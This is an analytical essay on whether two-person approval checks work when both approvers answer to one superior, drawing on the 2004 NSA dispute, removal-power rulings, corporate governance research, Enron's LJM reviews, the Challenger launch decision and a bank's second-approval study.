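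This suggests that dismissals can provoke outsiders to act, but these outsiders had time. An administration can appoint another prosecutor, and a court can still order a president to produce tapes weeks later. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that nobody can recall a nuclear missile, so a public reaction that began the morning after a launch would be too late to stop it. Under Nixon, the Justice Department had three heads in one evening. If a president could replace two keyholders that quickly before a first strike, the protection would depend on whoever happened to learn of it that night.

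### March 2004

In March 2004 the White House bypassed an attorney general's objection without dismissing anyone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush had authorised the National Security Agency to intercept certain communications into and out of the United States without the usual court orders, and had approved other intelligence activities that remained secret. He had to renew the programme periodically, and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, customarily certified each renewal "as to form and legality".

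For most of the first two years, Ashcroft based his certification on the work of a single lawyer in his department, John Yoo, because the White House strictly limited who could know about the programme. After Yoo left in 2003, two other lawyers, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, reviewed his opinions. They concluded that the opinions did not accurately describe some of the programme's activities and could not show that those activities were legal. Ashcroft, whose approval had in practice been a condition of each renewal, later wrote that he had been certifying the programme on a mistaken impression of what it contained.

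Early in March 2004 Ashcroft agreed that there were legal problems, and then fell seriously ill. His deputy, James Comey, became acting attorney general and declined to support renewing the programme unless the White House changed it. On 9 March Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that thousands of lives were at stake. Cheney had already suggested, at a meeting without Comey, that the president might have to renew the programme without the Justice Department.

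On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. According to Comey's testimony to the Senate, Ashcroft described his legal concerns forcefully, then said his view didn't matter because he was not the attorney general, and pointed to Comey. Card later told Robert Mueller, the FBI director, that he and Gonzales had not known Comey was in charge. Whether or not they knew this, they were seeking Ashcroft's signature after Comey had refused to sign.

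The next morning, with the old authorisation about to expire, Bush signed a new one that Gonzales certified instead. In it, Bush asserted that his constitutional powers overrode any conflicting law. Gonzales told Goldsmith that the president had interpreted the law and that the department should not contradict him.

Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, and Ashcroft's chief of staff thought Ashcroft would probably resign too. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme. It said he would have to resign if Bush ordered it to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush later that morning. Comey explained the legal objections and had the impression that nobody had fully informed Bush of them. Mueller said he was considering resigning, and Bush told him to work with Comey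 and the others to resolve the problem.

The substitute signature had some effect in the meantime. Comey decided not to order the FBI to stop cooperating, because Goldsmith had concluded that the president's determination bound the whole executive branch. On 16 March, Gonzales replied to Comey's written objections that the president had settled the legal question. The next day, however, Bush decided to modify some of the activities and end others that the department considered legally unsupported.

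The timing suggests that the threatened resignations changed Bush's mind, although he may also have responded to arguments he was hearing properly for the first time. Either way, the officials prevailed after their formal approval had ceased to matter. The White House could find another lawyer to sign, but it could not replace the FBI so easily. It would also have struggled to explain why several senior officials were leaving at once over a programme the public knew nothing about.

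Bypassing the keyholder therefore failed partly because the president still needed the keyholder's colleagues. A threat to leave together does not always help the person who said no. In 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in support of the chief executive whom its board had dismissed. A president ordering a nuclear strike would depend on fewer people than Bush did, and on crews trained to act within minutes. In the 2004 dispute, more than a week passed between Comey's refusal and the changes, and the programme continued without the department's certification for six days of that time.

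Secrecy also made it easier for the White House to control who heard about the dispute and from whom. Outsiders can hardly respond to a keyholder's refusal if they hear about it only from people who want to bypass it. On 10 March the White House briefed eight congressional leaders on the dispute without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue, but Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who all attended, denied that there was any such consensus.

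### What the law lets a president do

Congress could try to protect the keyholders' jobs with a law barring the president from dismissing a defence secretary or attorney general who refused to certify a launch, except for misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes such a law very unlikely to survive.

The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By statute, he could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. On 29 June 2026 it struck the protection down by six votes to three and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

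Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Officers who help him use that power are using his authority, so he must be able to remove them at will. Voters can then hold him responsible for what they do. The opinion treats the president's power to dismiss cabinet secretaries at any time as undisputed. The weakness that Gronlund and colleagues found in the Betts and Waxman plan therefore predates the ruling, but the ruling prevents Congress from fixing it in the most obvious way.

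According to the opinion, most American states after independence had governors who could act only with the consent of a council. The framers of the Constitution rejected this arrangement because they thought it made the executive feeble and hid who was to blame for a bad decision. Charles Pinckney warned the Constitutional Convention that an able council would thwart a president, while a weak one would let him "shelter himself under their sanction". His point about a weak council also applies to a keyholder who signs because she fears dismissal, since her approval does not stop the superior and gives him someone to share the blame.

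Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two colleagues. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her argument that the text of the Constitution, its history and long political practice all allow Congress to limit the grounds for removing the heads of such commissions. She said the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown". Roberts replied that an agency free of the president is still subject to politics, and may simply come under stronger influence from Congress. His point also applies to second keys, because a keyholder whom one superior cannot dismiss may still depend on somebody else.

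The majority left open whether its rule covers the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, or certain specialised courts. In a separate case decided the same day, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court found that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

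So a president cannot dismiss every important official at will. But the *Slaughter* opinion connects the possible exception for the central bank to a distinct tradition dating back to the first national banks. A new board for approving nuclear strikes would have no such tradition, and it would deal with a power much closer to the president's role as commander in chief.

The ruling may also be a problem for the plan to rely on the vice president and the Speaker. In the 1790s the vice president and the chief justice sat on a commission that managed the national debt. Roberts accepts that the president could not remove either man from his main office, but says the president could have removed them from the commission. By the same reasoning, a president might claim the power to take the launch key from a vice president while leaving her in office. Roberts also denies that the early commissions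 show Congress thought it could transfer the president's power to someone else.

No court has applied any of this to nuclear weapons, and the dispute about trade regulation did not involve Congress's constitutional power to declare war. A law requiring Congress to authorise first use would therefore raise a different question from a law giving two individuals a veto. A president could avoid the constitutional difficulty by adopting the two-person plan voluntarily, but could revoke it just as easily.

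Lower-ranking keyholders may also be less protected from dismissal than before. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling was strikingly broad and might give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, though other precedents still protect them. If courts read it that way, a president could bypass a cabinet secretary and dismiss the official whose signature he needed.

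### Keyholders whom the superior has chosen

Dismissing a keyholder attracts attention, and a patient superior may be able to avoid it by appointing people who are likely to agree with them. Evidence on this comes from companies, where a chief executive often influences who joins the board and usually chooses the other senior executives.

In *Co-opted Boards*, published in 2014, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors at large American companies who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Boards with a higher share were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to results. Independent directors are those with no job or significant business at the company. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief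 executive took office was a better predictor of how closely a board monitored than the usual count of independent directors.

These results don't prove that being appointed under a chief executive makes a director lenient. Chief executives who perform well tend to stay longer, and more directors join during a long tenure, so a board appointed mostly under one chief executive may have had less reason to intervene. A confident chief executive might also attract both higher pay and sympathetic directors. Statistical controls reduce these problems but can't eliminate them, because directors aren't assigned to companies at random.

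In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), Vikramaditya Khanna, Han Kim and Yao Lu found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to be caught, when the chief executive had appointed more of the other top executives. Such appointments seemed to make fraud easier to coordinate and hide, and to make the chief executive less likely to lose the job if it was discovered. Ties from shared schools, earlier employers or social clubs had no significant effect, which suggests that owing one's position to the chief executive matters more than simply knowing him.

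Researchers can observe only the frauds that somebody discovers, so Khanna, Kim and Lu had to estimate separately how often companies cheat and how often they are caught. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Compliant colleagues may make a chief executive more likely to cheat, or a chief executive who already intends to cheat may pick compliant colleagues for that purpose. The second possibility is no more reassuring for someone deciding who should hold a second key, because a superior with bad intentions would be choosing the people whose approval he expected to need.

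Both studies measure supervision and wrongdoing, but neither measures how often people with a formal veto use it. They do suggest how appointments could change the earlier calculation. Suppose a superior fills both posts with people who would each refuse a bad order with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. He then gets both approvals at the first attempt with probability 0.36. With keyholders who refuse with probability 0.8, he would get both approvals with probability 0.21, even with unlimited dismissals, if each dismissal had a 0.3 chance of being stopped. Choosing compliant keyholders from the start would also leave outsiders no dismissal to react to.

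## Pressure on subordinate reviewers

A superior who has chosen his keyholders carefully may not need to dismiss them or give them orders. He still influences their careers, much of the information they see and the questions they answer. American companies' accounts are a good place to look for this kind of pressure, because they have needed two signatures since 2002 and one signatory usually works for the other.

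### Two signatures on the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each must state that they have reviewed the report, know of no materially false statement in it and believe that it presents the company's finances fairly. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if they do so wilfully.

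The finance chief therefore holds a second key, and she knows more than most keyholders about what she is approving because her department prepares the figures. But finance chiefs usually report to the chief executive, and Florackis and Sainani (2020) point out that this leaves them vulnerable to pressure to manipulate the accounts.

In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (2010, published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2011), Feng, Ge and colleagues tested this explanation, that finance chiefs falsify accounts because the chief executive presses them, against a simpler one, that they do it for their own gain because their shares and options rise in value with reported profits. They compared companies whose serious manipulations came to light between 1982 and 2005 through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets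 regulator, with matched companies that the SEC had not accused.

Finance chiefs' pay was about equally sensitive to company performance at the manipulating companies and the comparison companies, and those who took part in manipulation faced substantial legal consequences. Chief executives at the manipulating companies, however, had significantly stronger share-based incentives and more power than those at the comparison companies. In its published accounts, the SEC was also more likely to describe the chief executive than the finance chief as having orchestrated the manipulation, and more likely to ask the chief executive to give up the gains. Feng and colleagues conclude that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure.

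They also found that manipulating companies had changed finance chiefs significantly more often in the three years before the manipulation, which they take as a sign that a finance chief who refuses could lose her job. This is weaker evidence than the pay comparison because finance chiefs also leave companies that are doing badly, and some may resign when they see trouble coming. A count of departures can't separate these people from those who refused to cooperate.

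Feng and colleagues assume that the finance chiefs knew about the manipulation. They accept that a chief executive could have invented sales with the help of divisional managers and hidden this from the finance chief, but they think such cases are unusual. They also accept that some of the comparison companies may have cheated without being caught. That would distort the results if the SEC tended to pursue companies with powerful chief executives, though they know of no evidence that it does. A finance chief who cooperates with investigators also has good reason to blame the boss, which might bias the SEC's account of who led a scheme but could not change the pay figures.

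According to Compliance Week, the finance chiefs of WorldCom and the hospital company HealthSouth testified that their bosses made clear they would accept only a report that "hit the numbers", even after hearing that the company could not legitimately do so. A chief executive can press for false figures without explicitly asking for them, by repeatedly sending the report back. But the witnesses had an interest in saying this, and juries did not always believe them. HealthSouth's chief executive was acquitted of the accounting fraud, though WorldCom's went to prison.

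A chief executive may have more influence over a finance chief who arrived after him. According to the Darden School of Business, companies hire a new finance chief soon after a new chief executive 60 per cent of the time. Fuqua School of Business' *Incumbent CEOs Working With New CFOs Earn 10% More Money* reports that Duke University researchers found this 10 per cent pay gap in more than 20 years of data on large and medium-sized American companies. CFO Dive puts the gap at about $300,000 a year for a chief executive on the median package of $3.19 million. The researchers suspect that these chief executives press their finance chiefs to help the company meet analysts' profit forecasts, which raises the share price and with it the chief executive's pay. However, as with boards appointed mostly under one chief executive, success and long tenure may explain the pay gap without any pressure.

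Not every finance chief needs to be pressured into misreporting. Goizueta Business School's *CFOs & earnings misrepresentation* describes a survey in which finance chiefs listed raising the share price, meeting targets and benefiting themselves among the reasons for misrepresenting profits. Also, most of the manipulations that Feng and colleagues studied predate the 2002 law. The threat of prison may have made finance chiefs harder to pressure since then, but it did not change who they report to.

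### Whose incentives end up in the report

In *Implications of power*, Friedman (2014) built a mathematical agency model of a company whose chief executive can press the finance chief to bias a performance measure such as earnings. In an agency model, the owners have to motivate managers whose actions they cannot fully observe. Friedman's main result is that the chief executive's power over the finance chief affects how managers are best paid, how reliable the reports are, how much the company is worth and how much the managers can gain from knowing more than the owners.

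A much simpler model than Friedman's can show how one person's incentives affect another person's report. Suppose the finance chief overstates profits by an amount b. Each unit of overstatement raises her pay by f and the chief executive's by g. Overstating profits also exposes her to prosecution and troubles her conscience. The model counts this harm as cb²/2, so doubling the overstatement quadruples it. Because the chief executive can reward or punish her, she acts as if a fraction λ of his gain were her own. She chooses b to maximise fb + λgb − cb²/2, which gives b = (f + λg)/c.

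Let f = 1, g = 4 and c = 1. If the chief executive has no power over her (λ = 0), she overstates profits by 1. If λ is 0.5, she overstates them by 3. If the board removed her performance pay, she would still overstate profits by 2, because she would still be serving the chief executive's interests. The board would do better to leave her pay alone and take away his power over her, which would bring the overstatement back to 1.

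Drawing on their data, Feng and colleagues argue that changing finance chiefs' pay is not necessarily the only remedy. They suggest that boards or audit committees (groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts) take a larger part in hiring, assessing and retaining finance chiefs. In Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?*, one of the researchers says this kind of separation is difficult in practice, although at some companies the finance chief reports directly to the audit committee.

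The formula also suggests why researchers disagree about whose incentives matter. *CFO promotion-based incentives and earnings management* describes the results on this question as mixed. If λ is zero, the chief executive's pay has no effect on the accounts, and if λ is one, a dollar of incentive has the same effect whether he or the finance chief receives it. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions because the chief executives in their samples had different amounts of power. Friedman suggests that his model may explain these conflicting findings, and similar disagreements about the effects of the 2002 law. In the simple version, a law that doubled c would halve every overstatement, but the largest reductions would be at companies with powerful chief executives.

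In both models, pressure can gradually overcome integrity. A finance chief with a very high c would hardly overstate profits, so a chief executive who wanted false accounts would have to replace her. Friedman thinks boards and regulators should focus more on the people applying the pressure. He said in FEI Daily's *Powerful CEOs and Their CFO Scapegoats* that punishing whoever altered the figures is "all well and good", but it might be more useful to treat very powerful chief executives as a warning sign.

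### Reporting what the boss believes

Friedman's chief executive wants a biased report, but Prendergast (1993) shows in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that a subordinate may give one even to a firm that wants the truth.

A firm wants an employee to investigate something carefully, but it cannot see how hard she works or check her answer against the truth. It can compare her answer with her supervisor's own opinion. If both are trying to estimate the same thing, careful work will tend to bring her answer closer to his, so the firm can encourage effort by rewarding agreement. But once she has some idea of what he thinks, she can also earn the reward by repeating it.

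Suppose a reviewer estimates from her tests that 6 parts in every 1,000 are faulty, while her boss estimates 2 from separate, equally reliable evidence. If she has no idea of his opinion, her best guess at it is her own estimate, so she reports 6. If she knows his opinion exactly, she does best to report 2. Her tests then have no effect on her report, so the boss learns nothing from it, though he may take her agreement as confirmation.

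If she has only a rough idea of her boss's opinion, she mixes it with her own test result. Let s be her result and z her estimate of his opinion. Suppose she knew nothing about the fault rate beforehand, her tests and his evidence each have an error variance of 1, and her estimate of his opinion has an error variance of v. The report likely to come closest to his opinion is then (vs + 2z)/(v + 2). With s = 6 and z = 2, she reports 4 if v is 2, and 2.8 if v is 0.5. Her report therefore becomes less informative about the parts as her estimate of his opinion improves.

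Even without the reward, it would be reasonable for the reviewer to move some way towards the boss's view, because he has evidence too. If she knew his opinion exactly, the best estimate of the true fault rate would be 4, halfway between his 2 and her 6. A reviewer who reports 4 may simply respect his expertise, but her report can still mislead a boss who thinks it is independent. If he averages her 4 with his own 2, he gets 3 and counts his own evidence twice. A keyholder whose job is to provide a separate check should report 6 and leave the averaging to someone else.

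Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. He also expects the desire to conform to make decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. They may be right about what a contract could achieve, but few employers specify in a contract how they will reward disagreement. A superior who decides promotions on his general impression of people is closer to Prendergast's case.

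Conformity of this kind needs no threat, and the superior may not know it is happening. It gets worse when he states his opinion before asking for the reviewer's, which effectively sets v to zero. If a chief executive opens a meeting by saying the product looks ready, every later approval is less informative.

### Enron's two reviewers

In 1999 Enron's board let the company's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. He could therefore profit personally from deals in which he was supposed to serve Enron. The board recognised this conflict of interest and relied on the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, to contain it by reviewing and approving every transaction.

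Over the next two years Enron made more than 20 deals with the partnerships. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined them for the board in *Report of Investigation* after the losses became public. Enron had sold assets to the partnerships shortly before the end of a reporting period, and had later bought several back. It had also used LJM money to set up entities that promised to cover losses on its investments, but these entities relied mainly on Enron's own shares to pay. Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the insurance failed when its share price and its investments fell together. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

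Causey and Buy did not work for Fastow. An SEC complaint states that Causey reported directly to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, and Jeffrey Skilling, the president and later chief executive, and a Justice Department indictment gives much the same account. Buy's reporting line is less clear, but Powers and colleagues hold Skilling directly responsible for making sure that the people who reported to him carried out their oversight duties, which implies that Buy was one of them. Skilling was also Fastow's immediate supervisor, according to a U.S. Senate investigation published in July 2002. Skilling, who had personally supported the arrangement, was therefore the superior of both Fastow, who proposed the deals, and at least one of the two men who approved them.

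Neither reviewer asked whether the deals were good for Enron. Causey told the investigators his main task was to make sure the right people in the business units had signed off. Buy said his was to evaluate Enron's risk. When Enron sold an asset to LJM2, he and a subordinate sometimes checked the price against what Enron had paid for it. Powers and colleagues consider this the only point at which anyone properly examined the substance of the deals. Even if each man had caught nine in ten of the problems he looked for, a deal would have passed both reviews if its only fault was one that neither man looked for.

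Causey's reliance on the business units was especially risky. Enron's rules barred anyone who reported to Fastow from negotiating for Enron against his partnerships, but in at least 13 deals with LJM2 the company's negotiators did report to him, directly or indirectly. The board later believed it had Skilling's approval as well, but Skilling said he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed. Three seemingly separate approvals could therefore depend on assurances from people whose boss was on the other side of the deal.

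Enron's special form for LJM deals made approval easy. Somebody had already ticked the boxes confirming that the deal complied with various controls, so a reviewer only had to sign. One question was whether any outsider had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and the truthful answer was no if nobody had consulted one. Some forms lacked signatures, and some deals closed before anyone had completed the form. Neither reviewer set up a procedure for identifying every LJM deal, and some of the repurchases apparently never reached them.

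Pressure on pay and careers is clearest one level down. Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, reported to Fastow and had to negotiate with him on Enron's behalf. In March 2000 he complained to Skilling. McMahon said he spoke from handwritten notes, which said that he felt pressed to make a deal he thought was against Enron's interests and that "bonuses do get affected". Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. The investigators found no evidence that Skilling acted on the complaint, and McMahon soon accepted a transfer that ended his dealings with LJM.

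Ben Glisan, who succeeded McMahon as treasurer and also reported to Fastow, designed the first of the large self-insurance schemes known as the Raptors. In the last half of 2000 the Raptors accounted for more than 80 per cent of Enron's reported pre-tax profits. Glisan also accepted a share in another of Fastow's ventures, in which two employees each turned $5,800 into $1 million.

The directors who were supposed to supervise the reviewers knew little about the reviews. A board committee went through each year's LJM deals with Causey in 15 to 30 minutes, according to the Senate investigation. For the first review it had a single page that described each deal in ten words or fewer. By February 2001 two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay. Causey and Buy received a daily report showing this, but apparently neither told the board's committees. The following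 month Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, wrote to both men that the company needed to test the fairness of LJM deals more rigorously and get Skilling's signature more regularly.

When an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, warned Lay in August 2001 that the company might collapse in accounting scandals, Lay asked Enron's usual law firm to look into it. The firm advised against a wider investigation, partly because the chief accounting and risk officers, among others, had uniformly approved the deals, though they had examined very little before doing so.

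None of this shows that Skilling pressed Causey or Buy to approve a particular deal. Career pressure came mainly from Fastow and fell on the negotiators whose sign-off Causey relied on. Causey and Buy's narrow understanding of their own task seems to have mattered more than fear. Skilling contributed mainly by not correcting that understanding, although he was best placed to tell them to examine whether the deals were fair.

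Carelessness explains part of the failure. Powers and colleagues doubt that either man had enough time for the reviews or spent enough on them. But carelessness does not explain why nobody reported the Raptors' shortfall. Kaminski, one of Buy's subordinates, also testified that he had told Buy about Fastow's conflict of interest (Los Angeles Times, 2006).

Causey may have approved the transactions without any pressure. William Powers, who led the board's inquiry, said in remarks broadcast by CNN (2002) that Causey certainly knew the nature of the transactions and should have warned the board. SEC's *Richard A. Causey* alleges that he took part in fraudulent deals with LJM, and in 2005 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Both reviewers also had money at stake. At a U.S. House hearing in February 2002, where they declined to answer questions, a congressman said that Causey had cashed out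 $13.3 million of Enron stock and that Buy had received over $7 million in 2001 alone. A keyholder who gains from the action he is supposed to check may approve it no matter who his superior is.

Many people at Enron may also have deceived themselves. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models how self-deception spreads and finds that refusing to face bad news is contagious when one person's denial harms the others. If her colleagues will ruin the company whatever she does, an employee who faces the facts only learns of her losses earlier and more painfully, so she is tempted to deny them too. In a hierarchy, a leader's denial therefore has a particular influence on the people below. If so, shared error and the influence of a shared superior are not entirely separate explanations, because the superior may be the source of the error.

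### The night before the Challenger launch

At Enron there was no earlier refusal by Causey or Buy to compare with their approvals. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, is more informative because the person responsible for engineering advice first said no and then, within about half an hour, said yes.

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. The night before Challenger's launch was exceptionally cold for Florida, and Thiokol's engineers feared the rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time to hold back the burning gas. On the evening of 27 January, they explained this by teleconference to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed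 the discussion in its 1986 report on the accident.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their temperature on the coldest previous flight. More soot had leaked past them on that flight than on any other. Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so in practice Thiokol held a key.

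Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, argued that the evidence did not support a limit of 53 degrees. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to hold a private discussion in Utah, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, got up to explain the danger again, one with a sketch of the joint and the other with photographs of soot from earlier flights. They stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager agreed to recommend the launch, without giving the engineers a vote.

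Kilminster returned to the teleconference, read out the new recommendation and later signed it. In the signed version, he acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, but called the temperature data inconclusive. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials who gave final permission to launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

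Mason's remark about the management hat changed the question Lund was answering, though as far as the record shows, Mason neither ordered him to approve the launch nor threatened his job. Lund's role as head of engineering was to say whether the evidence supported a launch. Once he answered as a manager, he had to weigh that evidence against schedules, costs and the customer's wishes. The other three managers were already doing this, so Lund no longer provided a separate check.

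Judging the engineering risk was Lund's job as an engineer, and he had done it before Mason made his remark. This counts against a kinder interpretation of the remark, that someone had to make a judgement because the evidence was incomplete and the engineers could not say at exactly what temperature the O-rings would fail.

The other change came from NASA. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund told the commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not recognise the change until days later. Boisjoly described the meeting in similar terms.

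Changing what a reviewer must prove can reverse a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a seal will fail. She cannot show that the launch is safe, so it stops if approval requires proof of safety. She also cannot show that the seal will fail, so the launch goes ahead if stopping it requires proof of danger. If proof of safety means a failure chance below 1 per cent and proof of danger means one above 95 per cent, anyone whose estimate lies between those figures will block the launch under the first rule and allow it under the second. Whoever chooses the rule can therefore obtain approval even from an honest and fearless keyholder.

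Thiokol as a whole may have faced something like career pressure. Nobody at Marshall could dismiss Lund, but NASA was Thiokol's customer and could give future work to another company. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mason was therefore only one source of pressure on Lund, and was under pressure himself.

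The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal because flights kept returning safely despite it. On her account, the managers followed the usual rules for technical argument and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The engineers' case was weak by those rules because Thiokol's charts showed soot after a warm flight as well as a cold one, and the company had not previously asked for a limit of 53 degrees.

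The engineers missed the best evidence for their case. The discussion focused on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. The commission also counted the undamaged flights and found damage on only three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66 degrees or above, but on all four of those at 63 or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Everyone on the teleconference had access to these figures, but nobody combined them in this way. This part of the error was shared, so a second keyholder who answered to a different superior but had the same charts might not have stopped the launch.

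Shared error explains the reversal less well. Lund heard no important new evidence during the half-hour in private, and the engineers who knew the joint best had not changed their minds. But whom he was speaking for and what he was expected to prove had changed. If Mason had instead asked him to show that the O-rings would seal at a temperature they had never flown in, Lund would have had to give the same answer he gave at the start of the evening.

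## What two keys under one superior still prevent

Lund gave way because people he depended on wanted the launch. But most of what goes wrong under a superior is something he doesn't want. A chief executive doesn't want a technician to skip a safety step or a clerk to steal, so he has good reason to back the keyholder who stops them.

The best argument that two keys under one superior are real is that his power over the keyholders endangers the second key mainly when he wants the action himself. When a keyholder makes a mistake, turns rogue or receives a forged order, the superior usually sides with whoever refuses. Hering was satisfied with the crew-level checks, which addressed these dangers.

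### Mistakes, rogue keyholders and forged orders

A second reader catches many mistakes even if both readers have the same boss, but shared training limits the benefit. Suppose each keyholder misreads one message in 100. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same message once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each person's errors have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous manual, and that both keyholders always make these errors together. Both would then misread about one message in 900, which is about a ninth of the error rate for a single reader but 11 times the rate for two independent ones. Different superiors would improve on this only if they trained the keyholders differently or gave them different information.

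A rogue keyholder has to get his partner's approval without the superior's help. He can deceive her, but he can't dismiss her or cut her pay, and she can report him to someone who has that power over him. This holds only if the two have roughly equal standing, which Fastow and the Enron negotiators who reported to him did not.

Someone who forges an order cannot fire a keyholder who hesitates, and the longer she checks, the more likely she is to discover the forgery. A shared superior makes checking simpler because both keyholders know whom to ask. But one good forgery may fool them both if they accept the same code or the same voice on the telephone.

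### A second approval at a bank

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) measured the effect of a second approval inside one organisation, using about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank. Loan officers, whose pay rose with the amount they lent, could approve safer applications alone. Riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager, who earned a fixed salary, never spoke to the borrower and worked from an electronic copy of the same documents.

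The bank sent the riskier loans to the risk managers, so comparing all the loans with one approval to all those with two would be misleading. But it chose them by a rule with clear cutoffs, which Berg (2014) describes in an earlier version of the paper. The bank's system gave each application a credit rating, with 1 the best, and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Until April 2009, only loans for more than 100 per cent of the value needed a risk manager's approval. From May 2009, so did loans for 90 to 100 per cent of the value if the rating was 6, 7 or 8, along with some smaller loans rated 8. Berg could therefore compare borrowers just either side of a cutoff, and the same kinds of borrowers before and after the bank changed the rule.

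Among loans for 90 to 100 per cent of the value, those rated 5 never needed a second approval, while those rated 6 needed one only after the change. The share of loans defaulting within two years fell from 9.4 to 4.4 per cent for those rated 5, and from 14.2 to 2.5 per cent for those rated 6. Defaults fell in both groups as the economy improved, but the loans with the worse rating now defaulted less often. Berg estimates that the second approval cut defaults by more than half.

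Loan officers could have biased the comparison by adjusting an application's figures to avoid a review, so Berg sorted the loans by the figures the officers first entered. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though the estimate became less certain.

A keyholder who refused everything would also prevent defaults, so it matters which loans the risk managers rejected. They accepted about 80 per cent of the applications they saw. Berg estimates that 15 per cent of the loans they turned down would have defaulted within two years. That estimate fits a rejection rate of one in five, but his written formula assumes that a third of the loans were lost, which gives 10 per cent. The bank earned a margin of only about 1 per cent a year, so it would probably have lost money on these loans at either default rate.

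Berg thinks the second approval worked because the risk managers had the "same information, different incentives", as he put it in his 2014 conference slides. He compares them to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Candidates rarely failed, but the prospect of facing him was enough to keep the process honest. Berg found no sign that experience explained the result, since the second approval helped experienced loan officers as much as inexperienced ones.

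Some of the effect may still come from having a second person check the application. One application that a risk manager rejected listed the same rental income twice. This may have been a simple mistake, which any careful colleague might have caught. In another rejected application, a couple with no savings and two expensive car loans wanted to buy an old house and hadn't budgeted for the repairs. A loan officer could easily have noticed the missing repair costs, but his pay gave him a reason to ignore them.

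Berg does not say who the two approvers reported to, but the same bank employed them both, set their pay and decided which loans needed two approvals. This is encouraging for keys under shared management because it shows that one employer can give two people different interests and benefit from their disagreements.

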